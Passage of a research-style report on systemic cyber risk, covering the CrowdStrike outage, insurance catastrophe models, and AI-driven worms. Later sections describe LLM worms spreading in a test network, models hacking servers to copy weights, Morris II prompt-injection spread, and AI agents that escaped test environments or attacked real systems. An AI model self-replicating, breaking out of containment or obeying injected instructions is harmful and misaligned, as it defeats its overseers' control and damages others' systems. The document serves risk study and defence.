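On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike caused one of the largest computer outages ever, with no attacker or worm involved. Its software runs on customers' machines and regularly receives small files that describe new threats. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that a bug in a checking tool let a faulty file through. Windows machines that loaded the file crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes.

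Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the outage affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. ITPro's *Millions of devices bricked and $5.4 billion in losses* notes that the true number was higher, because Microsoft counted only customers who share their crash reports. The 8.5 million figure is 37 times the number of machines WannaCry infected in seven hours. An update service like CrowdStrike's is already connected to every machine it can affect, whereas a worm has to find machines to infect.

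Customers could choose to run an older version of CrowdStrike's main program, but the threat files went to everybody at once. CrowdStrike has since promised to send them to a small group first. If it had tried the faulty file on 1% of these machines, about 85,000 would have crashed, and CrowdStrike would probably have noticed the fault.

Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* breaks this down by sector, with the largest losses in health care ($1.94 billion), finance ($1.15 billion) and air travel ($0.86 billion). Digital Watch's *Financial Times*, a summary of that newspaper's reporting, puts the total damage at about $15 billion, most of it uninsured.

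The CrowdStrike outage cost insurers relatively little. Parametrix expected them to cover only 10% to 20% of the Fortune 500's losses, or $540 million to $1.08 billion, according to Artemis' *Parametrix estimates CrowdStrike insured losses at between $540m and $1.08bn*. CyberCube, which sells risk models to insurers, estimated $400 million to $1.5 billion, and Wood, in *CrowdStrike*, reports a later range of $300 million to $1 billion. Many policies pay nothing for the first eight hours of an outage, and some pay less if an attack didn't cause it. Guy Carpenter, which arranges insurance for insurers, found that the outage affected less than 1% of companies with cyber cover.

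The damage was also easy to undo. The faulty file stopped machines from starting but did not destroy their data, and CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99% of its customers' Windows machines were back online ten days later. Even at $15 billion, the outage cost about $1,800 per machine, roughly a tenth of the per-machine estimate for NotPetya.

An attacker who hijacked a security company's updates, as NotPetya's developers hijacked M.E.Doc's, could have done more damage in those 78 minutes by sending a wiper to millions of machines. The wiper would not have needed to copy itself.

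Smaller shared failures are now fairly common. In 2025, ransomware hit MUSE, a check-in program, and disrupted Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin airports. An expert quoted by S&P Global (2025) said insurers watch this kind of event closely, because one supplier's outage produces many modest claims at dozens of insurers.

### How models estimate a 1-in-200-year loss

European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a year so bad that it has only a 0.5% chance of happening. They can check their estimates for hurricanes against more than a century of storms. But large cyber events go back less than 30 years, and most of the early ones cost insurers almost nothing because few companies had cover.

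Modelling companies therefore simulate the losses. They list possible events, such as a worm that attacks Windows or a week-long failure at a cloud provider, and assign each a yearly probability. They estimate which insured firms depend on which technology, how long each firm would be out of action and how much its policy would pay. Then they simulate, say, 50,000 years and rank them by loss, so the loss in the 250th worst year is the 1-in-200-year loss.

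The probabilities are largely expert judgement, and changing them can completely change the estimated loss. If a model includes one event that costs $30 billion and has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, the 1-in-200-year loss is at least $30 billion. If the chance is 1 in 500, the 1-in-200-year loss no longer includes that event. The historical record isn't enough to determine which probability is right, because even 25 years without such an event are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a rate anywhere from one every eight years to one every million years.

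Three commercial models gave widely different loss estimates when Guy Carpenter compared them in 2023 (Carrier Management, 2023). The highest estimate for a 1-in-50-year loss was more than four times the lowest, and it exceeded the lowest estimate for a 1-in-200-year loss. Singh (2024) reported that, even after all three companies had revised their models, the results still diverged, mainly because the models treat company revenue and industry differently. Insurance Insider's *Global 1-in-200-year cyber industry loss could hit $46bn* gives a top figure 38% above the previous year's.

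In *Triple threat* (Georgiou 2024), the insurers Beazley and Munich Re and the broker Gallagher Re built a simpler public model of three malware attacks: a worm, a hijacked software update and an attack on a single industry. They chose assumptions close to the worst they thought technically possible and gave no probability because no current data could support one. The worm hit the most firms, but its average victim lost less than in the other two attacks. The worm and the hijacked update caused the largest insured losses. In the worst case, losses were more than twice the market's annual premiums, which the model put at $13 billion.

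Guy Carpenter (2025) and the modelling company Cyence estimated the 1-in-100-year loss from a single event at $9.9 billion for the United States alone, which is 2.5 to 3 times what NotPetya cost insurers in today's money.

| Source | Area | Frequency | Insured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier Management | World | 1 in 50 years | $5.5–24.4 billion |
| Carrier Management | World | 1 in 200 years | $15.6–33.4 billion |
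| CyberCube | World | 1 in 200 years | up to about $35 billion |
| Insurance Insider | World | 1 in 200 years | up to $46 billion |
| Georgiou | World | none given | over $26 billion |
| Guy Carpenter | United States | 1 in 100 years | $9.9 billion |

The worldwide figures are all in the tens of billions, but this agreement is only weak support for them because the modellers draw on the same few events and read each other's work. The CrowdStrike outage was also a weak test. CyberCube said to expect an event like it every two to six years, but also that it could be the largest loss in the 20-year history of dedicated cyber insurance. Both can be true because the market used to be much smaller, so the same outage would have cost it less.

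The models also have lighter tails than the loss data. With an alpha of 0.7, a loss four times rarer should be about seven times as large. In the 2023 comparison, the 1-in-200-year loss was at most six times the 1-in-50-year loss, even using the highest estimate of the former and the lowest of the latter. Policy limits probably explain part of this difference because they cap what insurers pay. For the same reason, these figures don't set an upper limit on total damage. If insurers paid a third of the cost, as with NotPetya, a $46 billion insured loss would mean about $140 billion of damage. If they paid 10% to 20%, as Parametrix expected after the CrowdStrike outage, the same insured loss would mean $230 billion to $460 billion of damage.

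### What catastrophe bonds imply

Insurers can pass some of this risk to investors with catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money and receive interest, but if a specified disaster happens, the insurer keeps some or all of it. The first four cyber bonds on the open market, sold around the end of 2023, raised about $415 million. They paid roughly 9% to 13% a year more than safe investments, while modeled losses averaged only about 1% to 2% a year.

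For an investor who could lose everything, 10% extra interest covers the expected loss from a disaster that happens about once in ten years. Buyers presumably thought the disaster was less likely than that, but the price doesn't show how much less. They may have trusted the models and wanted extra interest for the uncertainty, or they may have thought the models were too optimistic. The CrowdStrike outage did not trigger any of the bonds.

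Prices for ordinary cyber reinsurance, which insurers buy to cover their own large losses, fell by 32% in the January 2026 renewals, according to Insurance Business' *Cyber's great contradiction*. This was the steepest drop on record, and it happened mainly because so much capital was available. In the same round, an insurer bought the first $1 billion of cover for extreme cyber losses. Guy Carpenter's *Cyber 2025* (2026) also describes ample capacity. Low prices show that investors are willing to take the risk, but a long period without a disaster would lower prices even if the danger had not changed. The January prices were also set before AI models became much better at writing exploits later in 2026.

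### Can insurers cover the worst case?

Mario Greco, the chief executive of the insurer Zurich, told the *Financial Times* in December 2022 that cyber risk would become uninsurable, and he called for public schemes like those that cover terrorism and earthquakes in some countries. The US Treasury had begun asking that autumn whether the government should help pay for catastrophic cyber losses. Chubb, another large insurer, compares a cyber catastrophe to a pandemic, according to Insurance Business' *The US$50 billion claim keeping insurers awake*. An insurer can offset hurricane losses on one coast with policies in Japan, but a pandemic or a worm can hit every country in the same week.

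Johansmeyer, who compiled the list of cyber catastrophes, is the best-known sceptic. He argues that cyber damage is largely reversible, because a company can restore a wiped computer from a backup, while a flooded factory may take years to rebuild. He also notes that the losses have been small. An article on Artemis called NotPetya "a drop in the bucket" compared with property catastrophes, 57 of which had cost over $1 billion each in the United States and Canada since 2008. Verisk now estimates that natural catastrophes cost insurers $171 billion in an average year. Losses from all 24 events on Johansmeyer's list total about $365 billion, even with the inflated early estimates included, and most of that was uninsured.

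Johansmeyer is right about the record, and the CrowdStrike outage supports the point about reversibility. But Maersk could rebuild its network after NotPetya only because a power cut had saved one server in Ghana, and a worm that also destroyed backups would do damage much harder to reverse. Restoring the computers also doesn't bring back lost sales. We would expect a short record to show moderate losses even if the distribution of losses had a very heavy tail.

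The Geneva Association (2023), an insurers' research group, reports that some simulations of a rare, industry-wide event produce insured losses comparable to those of some natural catastrophes. It also reports that other scenarios produce much larger losses, and that the estimates are very sensitive to their assumptions.

The two sides are partly talking about different losses. The market could probably absorb the events in the models. Georgiou and colleagues concluded that it would survive their worst case, and $46 billion is less than insurers paid for Hurricane Katrina in today's money. But the models count only insured losses, and policies commonly exclude war and power grid failures. The models therefore mostly omit the losses that Greco worries about, in which an attacker takes control of vital infrastructure. Growth could also strain the market. CyberCube projects that American cyber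 premiums could reach $45 billion by 2034, five times their recent level, and that insurers would need more than $100 billion of capital to back them.

### AI in insurance policies

Most cyber policies cover break-ins and malicious code whether or not AI was involved, so they would normally cover an attack with an AI-assisted worm unless a state was behind it. Some insurers have made this explicit. In 2024, the American cyber insurer Coalition added wording that counts a security failure caused by AI as a covered event.

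Other insurers want to limit their coverage, though mainly for a different risk. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude claims from their customers' own use of AI, such as those over a chatbot's false statements. Insurers worry about accumulation here too, because thousands of companies may rely on the same model and suffer from the same mistake.

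AI-driven worms would be especially hard for catastrophe models to account for. Insurers estimate how much they could lose in a single outbreak by counting the customers that share a program or a supplier. A worm that chooses a different weakness on each machine could hit customers that share neither, and the insurer would have recorded their risks as independent.

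## What changes when an AI model steers the spread

Because an AI-driven worm chooses a method for each machine, a single patch no longer ends the outbreak. Suppose there are 20 common kinds of weakness, each present on 5% of machines and independent of the others. A worm that exploits only one of them can infect 5% of machines, and it can infect none once everybody has fixed that weakness. A worm that can exploit all 20 can infect 1 − 0.95²⁰ of machines, or 64%. If everybody fixes one of the 20, the share it can infect falls only to 62%.

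The real gain would be smaller because weaknesses cluster on the same machines. A company that never changes its default passwords probably installs patches late too. In the extreme case, where the same 5% of machines have all 20 weaknesses, the worm with 20 methods can infect no more machines than the worm with one.

Ordinary worms can also carry several methods. The Morris worm had four, and NotPetya combined leaked exploits with stolen passwords. Guan and colleagues accept this and note that existing hacking toolkits can try many known exploits automatically. But they argue that fixed code works poorly against weaknesses that differ from one machine to the next, such as a wrongly set permission or a mistake in a company's own website. No ready-made exploit exists for these, so an attacker has to study the machine, guess what is wrong and test the guess. A model therefore mostly lengthens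 the list of methods for well-known flaws, but it also makes possible attacks on misconfigured machines that earlier worms could hardly attempt.

### The Toronto experiment

Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, built their worm around an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. The model was small enough to fit on a single GPU, the type of processor that runs most AI models. They tested the worm on an isolated network of 33 machines that imitated a company's, with Linux servers, Windows machines and connected devices. Five of the machines counted as having a GPU. Copies of the worm on the other machines sent their prompts to a model running elsewhere, so the worm could also infect devices too weak to run a model.

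In an average seven-day run, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained full control of 23.1 machines and started a new copy of itself on 20.4. It therefore took over 70% of the network's 33 machines. The paper reports 73.8%, but that is the share of the identified vulnerabilities. Copies produced further copies for 5.1 generations on average and seven at most. Because the worm could rewrite its own code, the researchers checked each machine directly rather than relying on the worm's logs alone.

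Only 44% of single attempts to take over a machine succeeded. In two thirds of the failures, the model's plan was sound but its code was faulty. The worm made up for this by trying again. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance, at least one of three would succeed 82% of the time. Retrying helped less than that because some machines were much harder to take over than others.

The best evidence that an AI-steered worm differs in kind from an ordinary one is that the worm did about as well against general weaknesses as against specific published flaws. With each machine weighted equally, it succeeded in 55% of attempts on weaknesses such as default passwords and exposed interfaces, and in 52% of attempts on published flaws. An ordinary worm would need separate code for each weakness, and in many cases nobody could write that code without seeing the machine.

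People still did much of the work. The model kept making errors when installing the worm's software on unfamiliar machines, so the researchers wrote tools for the routine steps and left the model to deal with what went wrong. With these tools, 88% of successful break-ins led to a working copy of the worm. Guan and colleagues think the supporting software matters more than the model, which would mean that an attacker needs good engineers as well as a downloaded model.

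The researchers also added three machines with flaws published in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. The researchers had given it public write-ups, including instructions for exploiting two of the three flaws, so it did not work out these exploits from scratch. An ordinary worm's pool of vulnerable machines can only shrink after its release, as owners install patches, but a worm that can read new write-ups gains potential targets whenever somebody publishes a flaw and loses them as owners patch it.

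### What the test network left out

The researchers had put at least one weakness on every machine in the network. None of the machines ran antivirus software or an active firewall, nobody was defending the network, and every machine could reach every other. The worm also did nothing to conceal itself. A sceptic can fairly say that the experiment shows only how such a worm behaves on a vulnerable, undefended network.

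Guan and colleagues reply that they wanted to test the model's reasoning in isolation, and that they took the weaknesses from standard lists of what attackers exploit in practice. They left out concealment, and have not published the code or named the model, to make the work less useful to criminals. In their published answers to questions, they add that the worm left consistent traces, such as repeated use of the same stolen passwords, but that a future attacker could have a model try to hide them.

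The reply about concealment is reasonable, though hiding would probably require more model calls and slow the worm further. The reply about planted weaknesses leaves a larger problem. Slammer used only one tiny packet on a failed attempt, while the Toronto worm needed hundreds of model calls for each target. If only one machine in ten had a usable weakness, the worm could waste most of its computing time on the other nine, unless it could rule them out with little computation. Guan and colleagues accept that their results do not show whether the worm could find scarce targets on a well-protected network.

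The open layout also helped the worm. The largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix sets the threshold for an outbreak, and it is 32 when 33 machines can all reach each other. Splitting the machines into three separate groups of 11 lowers it to 10, so the worm would have to infect machines about three times as fast, relative to the rate of cleaning, to cause an outbreak. It also couldn't leave the group it started in.

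### Copying the model as well

In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on the separate skills that self-replication requires, such as obtaining computing resources and copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. They found that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. In 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence, in which a model had to break into a server, copy a set of weights to it and get the copied model to answer questions.

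Anthropic's models quickly improved at replicating themselves by hacking. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs (6%). Opus 4.5, released in November, succeeded in 16% of runs, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 29 of 36 (81%). OpenAI's models rose from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an outside expert who considers this trend the new part of the study.

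However, Claude's task was to install Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rather than to copy itself, because Air and colleagues had no access to Claude's weights. The rise from 6% to 81% came almost entirely from progress at installing a large, awkward program on an unfamiliar machine. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs, and Opus 4.6 did so in 35 of 36, but Opus 4 mostly failed later, when it had to move the weights and start the copied model. The target was too easy to show whether the models had become better at breaking in.

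Open-weight models copied themselves. The most successful, a version of Qwen with 27 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that runs on a single high-end GPU, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs (33%). In a longer test, the researchers started it once on a server in Canada. It copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy reached one in Finland, and the Finnish copy reached one in India. Each server had a different weakness. The chain ran for 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped it.

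An outbreak grows only if each copy makes more than one new copy on average, and each copy in the chain made just one. At a 33% success rate, a worm whose copies each try one target produces an average of a third of a new copy per copy and soon dies out. If each copy tries ten similar targets, the average rises above three. A worm can therefore survive a high failure rate if it finds enough targets, but Palisade gave each copy the address of its target, so the tests didn't measure how many it would find.

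Air and colleagues expect this search to be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. Few servers on the internet have a suitable GPU, and the worm would have to find ones it could also reach and break into. Their test targets had a single easy weakness, no defences, and login details stored where real websites rarely keep them.

The chain was fast, though, averaging 54 minutes per copy. If every copy had kept finding new targets at that pace, the number of copies would have doubled about once an hour, which is close to Halstead and Righetti's estimate for WannaCry. So a worm that carries its own model is not necessarily slow. The Toronto worm was slow because it used a small model against many different machines, whereas Palisade's model had easy targets and powerful processors.

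Such copying is easy to spot if anyone is watching for it. The weights of the largest Qwen model in the study take up about 119 gigabytes, compared with about 400 bytes for Slammer, and moving them over a one-gigabit connection takes at least 16 minutes. A hijacked GPU also runs hot and draws attention if its owner needs it. Air and colleagues point out that large model files and busy GPUs are normal at companies that use AI, and that the copies differed in how they moved and set up the files. The copies would therefore be harder to spot in a data centre than in an accountant's office, though such an office rarely has the necessary processors.

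### Household devices

Zhou and Freeman asked whether a worm could run without data-centre processors. They found that a model with 9 billion parameters could get a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware, including unfamiliar ones. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when they had to do all the steps in sequence.

The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) summarises two further tests. In one, Zhou and Freeman split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 cheap Android TV boxes, where it produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second. The other used a closed network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a much larger open-weight model, got copies onto all eight machines in four of five trials. No other open-weight model in the test completed the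 whole cycle.

The imitation devices had an open port that required no login, and Zhou and Freeman accept that real attacks would succeed no more often than this, and probably less. The devices were also too small to hold the model in charge of the copying, which ran elsewhere. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the tests involved no self-replication, no hacking and no agency, and that the researchers had engineered the setup to succeed. He is right that no device hosted a model that then copied itself to another device. Zhou and Freeman don't claim otherwise, and they write that nobody has "a full rogue replicator" yet. The real disagreement is over their forecast, which they call rough, that small models will match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

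The speed limit is severe for the TV boxes. Together, 15 boxes generate 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day. If breaking into one device takes 300 model calls of 300 tokens each, or 90,000 tokens, the boxes would need almost three days per device. Capturing the 15 devices needed to run a second copy of the model would take about 40 days. Zhou and Freeman's doubling time of days therefore requires a smaller model, an easier way in, or both.

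Smaller models run much faster but are less reliable. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes an informal test of a model with 1 billion parameters on a cheap home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. The model wrote about 13 tokens a second, over 30 times as fast as the model on the TV boxes, but it also produced a command for a garage light that wasn't on its list of permitted devices. A version with 4 billion parameters would have left too little memory for the computer's normal job. A worm on such a device would therefore have to use either a small model that makes elementary mistakes or a larger one that disrupts the device's normal work, which the owner may notice.

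One advantage of household devices for a worm is that hardly anybody monitors or updates them. The worm would spread very slowly, but infected devices would also be removed slowly, and whether an outbreak survives depends on the balance between the two rates.

### Slow growth against slow defenders

The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half of its network, infecting roughly three machines a day. Slammer spread across the whole internet in minutes. The number of machines infected by the Toronto worm also grew linearly at first rather than exponentially.

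The worm could go from one machine to half of the network in five days either by adding three machines a day or by doubling every 30 hours. The difference matters for a large outbreak. To match WannaCry's 230,000 infections, the worm would need about two centuries at three machines a day, but only about three weeks if it kept doubling every 30 hours.

The experiment can't show which is more realistic. The network was too small for more than about five doublings, and the worm infected the easy machines first. The researchers also ran the model on a shared pool of GPUs, so new infections may have added copies of the worm without adding much computing capacity to run the model. In a separate test, installing a full model on captured GPUs worked in 22 of 32 attempts.

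If model calls are the bottleneck, growth depends on how many captured machines have a suitable GPU. Suppose one GPU can support three successful infections a day. If 15% of new victims have a GPU, as on the Toronto network, and installing the model works 69% of the time, the worm's GPU supply doubles every 2.2 days. If only 1% have one, it doubles about every 34 days. This limit will probably weaken, because the worm could look for machines with GPUs first and ordinary computers are becoming better at running models.

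Slow growth gives defenders time only if they use it. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder. The worm's R₀, the number of machines each copy goes on to infect, is 0.69 times the average time to removal divided by the doubling time without removals:

| Doubling time | Removal after 1 day | After 10 days | After 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 hours | 14 | 140 | 1,400 |
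| 2 days | 0.35 | 3.5 | 35 |
| 30 days | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2.3 |

At WannaCry's estimated speed, cleaning up individual machines could not realistically stop the outbreak, so defenders would need something that works everywhere at once. At a doubling time of two days, ordinary detection would end the outbreak if companies found infected machines within a day, but the outbreak would grow if they took ten days. The bottom row is closest to the household devices, where even a very slow worm might survive because device owners almost never remove it.

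Removing the worm from a machine isn't enough if other weaknesses remain, because the next copy can get in through one of them. The worm's slowness makes local clean-up more useful, but its variety of methods makes it less likely that a single measure could stop the whole outbreak. One patch closed the flaw that EternalBlue exploited, and registering one web address shut down WannaCry. An AI-driven worm would not need the same flaw on every machine or a central server. Guan and colleagues conclude that AI companies could not stop such a worm by refusing requests or cutting off accounts, since it runs on a downloaded model. Safety training also offers only weak protection. The largest Qwen model refused 77 of 124 first attempts in Palisade's tests, but anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can retrain it not to refuse.

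The copies would still share features that security products could search for, such as the model's files, the supporting software and any mistakes in that software. In some of Palisade's runs, the model downloaded Qwen's weights from Hugging Face, a public library of models, instead of copying them from the previous server. A worm that relied on such downloads would have a central supplier, which could try to block it the way npm blocks infected packages.

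### Worms that leave the model behind

A worm can use an AI model that somebody else runs instead of carrying a large one itself. Morris II, which Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated in 2024, was a piece of text that spread among AI email assistants. When an assistant read the text in a message, it copied the text into messages it sent, which other assistants then read. Nassi, Bruce Schneier and Oleg Brodt have since used the term "promptware" for the wider class of attacks that work through instructions hidden in what an AI system reads.

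Guan and colleagues distinguish worms like Morris II from their own because these worms infect the model but don't use it to plan the attack. Morris II resembles an ordinary worm in this way. It carries a fixed message and can infect only assistants that obey the message and can send email. An assistant's provider could protect all its users with one filter. But the worm can spread as fast as email, and an infected assistant already has its owner's contacts and permission to write to them.

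The Alignment Forum post *personality self replicators* describes a case between these two. Agents built with OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act for its user over long periods, get their character and goals from small text files of about 50 kilobytes. Such an agent could copy these files to another computer and keep using a commercial model over the internet. The files are over two million times smaller than the largest Qwen model's weights, and the agent could use a far more capable model than the Toronto worm did. However, the company that runs the model could cut off every copy of the agent at once. An attacker who wants a worm this small and capable has to accept that weakness, at least until open-weight models are good enough to replace the commercial one.

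### Outside the laboratory

The Toronto prototype has never run outside its test network, but attackers have used the two halves of an AI-driven worm separately. Guan and colleagues cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operations and people stepped in at only four to six decision points. The attackers chose the victims, and Claude did not copy itself. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse of its models from December 2025 to August 2026. It argues that the main danger is broader than new exploits, because AI lets attackers work faster and against more targets at every stage.

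The worms in software registries copy themselves. AI may have helped to write them, but they behave like fixed code, since investigators can recognise the same worm from one outbreak to the next.

These cases don't rule out that an AI-driven worm is already spreading. Investigators usually link infections to one outbreak by finding the same exploit or file on every machine. A slow worm that entered each company by a different route could look like a series of unrelated break-ins, especially if it ran a popular model that many of the victims also used.

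In 2026, AI agents got out of their operators' control without any attacker involved. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face on their own, and later said the incident had affected four services. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents, involving six runs and three models, according to CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. A misunderstanding with a partner had left the test environment connected, and the models attacked real systems as if they were part of the exercise. OpenAI's models, by contrast, had used a zero-day to reach the internet.

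Anthropic's incidents resemble the Morris worm in one respect: someone misjudged the environment a program would run in, and the program did harm that nobody wanted while working much as designed. OpenAI's case is closer to an escape, since the models broke through a barrier meant to hold them. But none of these accounts describes models copying themselves, so the damage could not compound, and the companies could end it by stopping the runs. Air and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests up to 2025, although the models' measured ability to self-replicate had risen from 5% to 60% in two years.

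## Estimates of the risk from AI-assisted worms

An AI-assisted worm keeps the same code after release, so its risk is easier to estimate than that of a worm that picks new methods as it spreads. Halstead and Righetti have made the most detailed estimate for AI-assisted worms. They estimate how much more damage worms would do each year if AI let many more people build elite exploits. Building these exploits is the main technical obstacle to another WannaCry.

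### The GovAI model

The model sorts attackers into five classes by the largest operation each could carry out. The numbers of actors come from a small survey and are uncertain:

| Class | Largest operation | Number of actors |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | One person, several days, $1,000 | about 1 million |
| Professional hackers | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | 10,000–100,000 |
| Criminal and terrorist groups | 10 people, several months, $1 million | 100–1,000 |
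| Mid-level states, such as North Korea and Iran | 100 people, a year, $10 million | 10–50 |
| Leading states, such as the United States, China and Russia | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | about 5 |

Capability is the chance that an actor in a class could build a data-destroying worm within a year. Willingness is the chance that at least one actor in the class would release such a worm if it could. Multiplying the two gives p, the yearly chance of an attack from that class. If the classes act independently, the chance of at least one attack is

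P(attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Adding the five chances together would double-count any year in which two classes attacked. The expected damage is P(attack) times the damage an attack would do. The model includes only the first attack in a year, because that attack could prompt better security or inspire imitators.

Halstead and Righetti's median estimates for a mid-level state are a 33% chance of being able to build an elite exploit, near certainty of being able to do the rest of the work, and a 4% chance of being willing to attack. The product is 1.3%. For leading states, the same calculation is 95% × 100% × 3%, or 2.9%. The other three classes of actor add almost nothing, and the combined chance is 4.2% a year, or one attack about every 24 years. If each attack cost $10 billion, as NotPetya did, the expected damage would be $420 million a year. At $100 billion,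 Halstead and Righetti's figure for the worst versions of the 2017 worms, it would be $4.2 billion a year.

They also put these questions to cybersecurity experts and to superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Multiplying each group's published medians gives very different results:

| Yearly chance of an attack | Halstead and Righetti | Experts | Superforecasters |
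|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Professional hackers | 0.01% | about 0 | 0.03% |
| Criminal and terrorist groups | 0.1% | 0.03% | 11% |
| Mid-level states | 1.3% | 8% | 12% |
| Leading states | 2.9% | 32% | 5% |
| At least one attack | 4% | 38% | 26% |

(A product of medians only approximates what the typical respondent would have calculated.)

The groups disagree mostly about whether attackers who could release a destructive worm would choose to do so. The superforecasters thought it 90% likely that some criminal or terrorist group would, while Halstead and Righetti put this at 4%. For leading states, the experts put the chance at 35%, and Halstead and Righetti put it at 3%.

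The absence of such a worm since NotPetya is evidence against the higher figures. If the yearly chance had been 38%, the chance of seeing none from 2018 to the end of 2025 would have been only 2%. It would have been 9% at a yearly chance of 26%, and about 70% at 4%. Halstead and Righetti based their estimates of willingness partly on the same record, so it does not independently test the lowest figure. But anyone who prefers 38% needs a reason to think attackers have recently become more willing or more able.

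### Adding AI to the model

In the AI scenario, a study finds that access to the best models lets 25% of professional hackers build elite exploits with three months of full-time work. By default, the models are open-weight and have no safeguards.

Suppose we change only this number in Halstead and Righetti's medians, from 0.1% to 25%. Professional hackers still have an 8% chance of managing the other steps in building a worm, so their yearly chance of an attack is 25% × 8% × 85%, or 1.7%. The chance of an attack from any class rises from 4.2% to 5.8%. If AI also raised the 8% to 80%, the total would be about 20%. At $100 billion per attack, the first change adds $1.6 billion a year and the second adds $16 billion.

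The risk depends heavily on whether a model that writes exploits can also help with the rest of the worm. Halstead and Righetti think it probably could, because both tasks draw on general coding ability. That seems right, and building a worm around a finished exploit is easier than writing the exploit. Their own estimate is an increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, with wide margins of error.

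The model treats everyone in a class as equally capable, a weakness that matters more once AI is included. A figure of 25% means a one-in-four chance that all professional hackers can build elite exploits, but in the scenario a quarter of them definitely can, which is at least 2,500 people. Suppose 100 professional hackers would release a destructive worm if they could, and each has a 2% chance (25% × 8%) of being able to. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 87%. With only ten such hackers it is 18%, still far above 1.7%. Halstead and Righetti say that, in retrospect, a separate parameter for the number of actors might have been better. Nobody has a good estimate of how many hackers would release such a worm if they could.

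### The survey's direct estimates

Respondents also estimated the total risk directly, without using the model. The Forecasting Research Institute helped run the survey in two waves. Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts answered in July and August 2025, and 13 superforecasters and four experts in December 2025 and January 2026. They read a 16-page version of the study that left out its authors' estimates, and received about $700 each on average. These are the medians:

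| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a $10 billion worm in 2026, with the AI advance | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage in 2026, without the advance | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected damage in 2026, with the advance | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The advance roughly tripled the chance of a $10 billion worm, which implies starting points of about 14% and 5%.

The direct questions were part of the first wave, in which only six experts completed the full survey. Even if those six had been a random sample of all experts, a range would have to span all their answers, from lowest to highest, to include the typical expert's view with 95% confidence. The researchers instead recruited people who were easy to reach, some of whom had already commented on drafts of the study. Respondents also had no chance to discuss their answers, and nobody can score a forecast about a hypothetical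 study that never takes place.

The respondents' figures without the AI advance also look high. WannaCry and NotPetya together cost about $11 billion to $14 billion, or a little over $1 billion a year averaged over 2016 to 2025. The respondents' figures are about ten times that, which Halstead and Righetti themselves find implausible.

The heavy tail weakens this objection. An 8% yearly chance of a $100 billion worm would add $8 billion a year to expected damage, yet there would still be a 43% chance of ten years passing without one. The record therefore does not rule out the respondents' figures, but it gives no particular support for a chance as high as 8%.

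The two answers are also hard to reconcile. Suppose worms that cost less than $10 billion contribute $3 billion of the superforecasters' $33 billion. The other $30 billion must come from the 15% of cases with a bigger worm, so the average damage in those cases would be $200 billion. The same calculation for the experts gives about $156 billion. Both averages exceed the roughly $150 billion that Halstead and Righetti use as a rough upper bound for an attack today. Respondents may have expected several worms in one year or a much worse worst case, or they may never have compared their two answers.

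The $150 billion bound largely removes the extreme tail from the model. A 0.1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion outbreak would add $1 billion a year to the expected damage. If the outbreak cost $4 trillion, about the top of the simple WannaCry extrapolation, it would add $4 billion, almost as much as the $4.2 billion from all the attacks in the worked example. A survey of 20 people is too small to distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance, but for a $4 trillion outbreak the higher chance would nearly double the expected damage, while the lower would raise it by about a tenth.

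The survey is more useful for estimating how much AI changes the risk than for estimating the level of risk. Someone who overestimates the danger of worms in general will probably do so both with and without the AI advance, so much of that error cancels out when the first estimate is divided by the second. The two groups' ratios for expected damage, 4.5 and 3.3, are also much closer together than their estimates for each class of attacker.

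### Whether AI has reached the threshold

The median forecast for this level of AI help was 2031 among experts and 2029 among superforecasters. Halstead and Righetti think both dates now look conservative because of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

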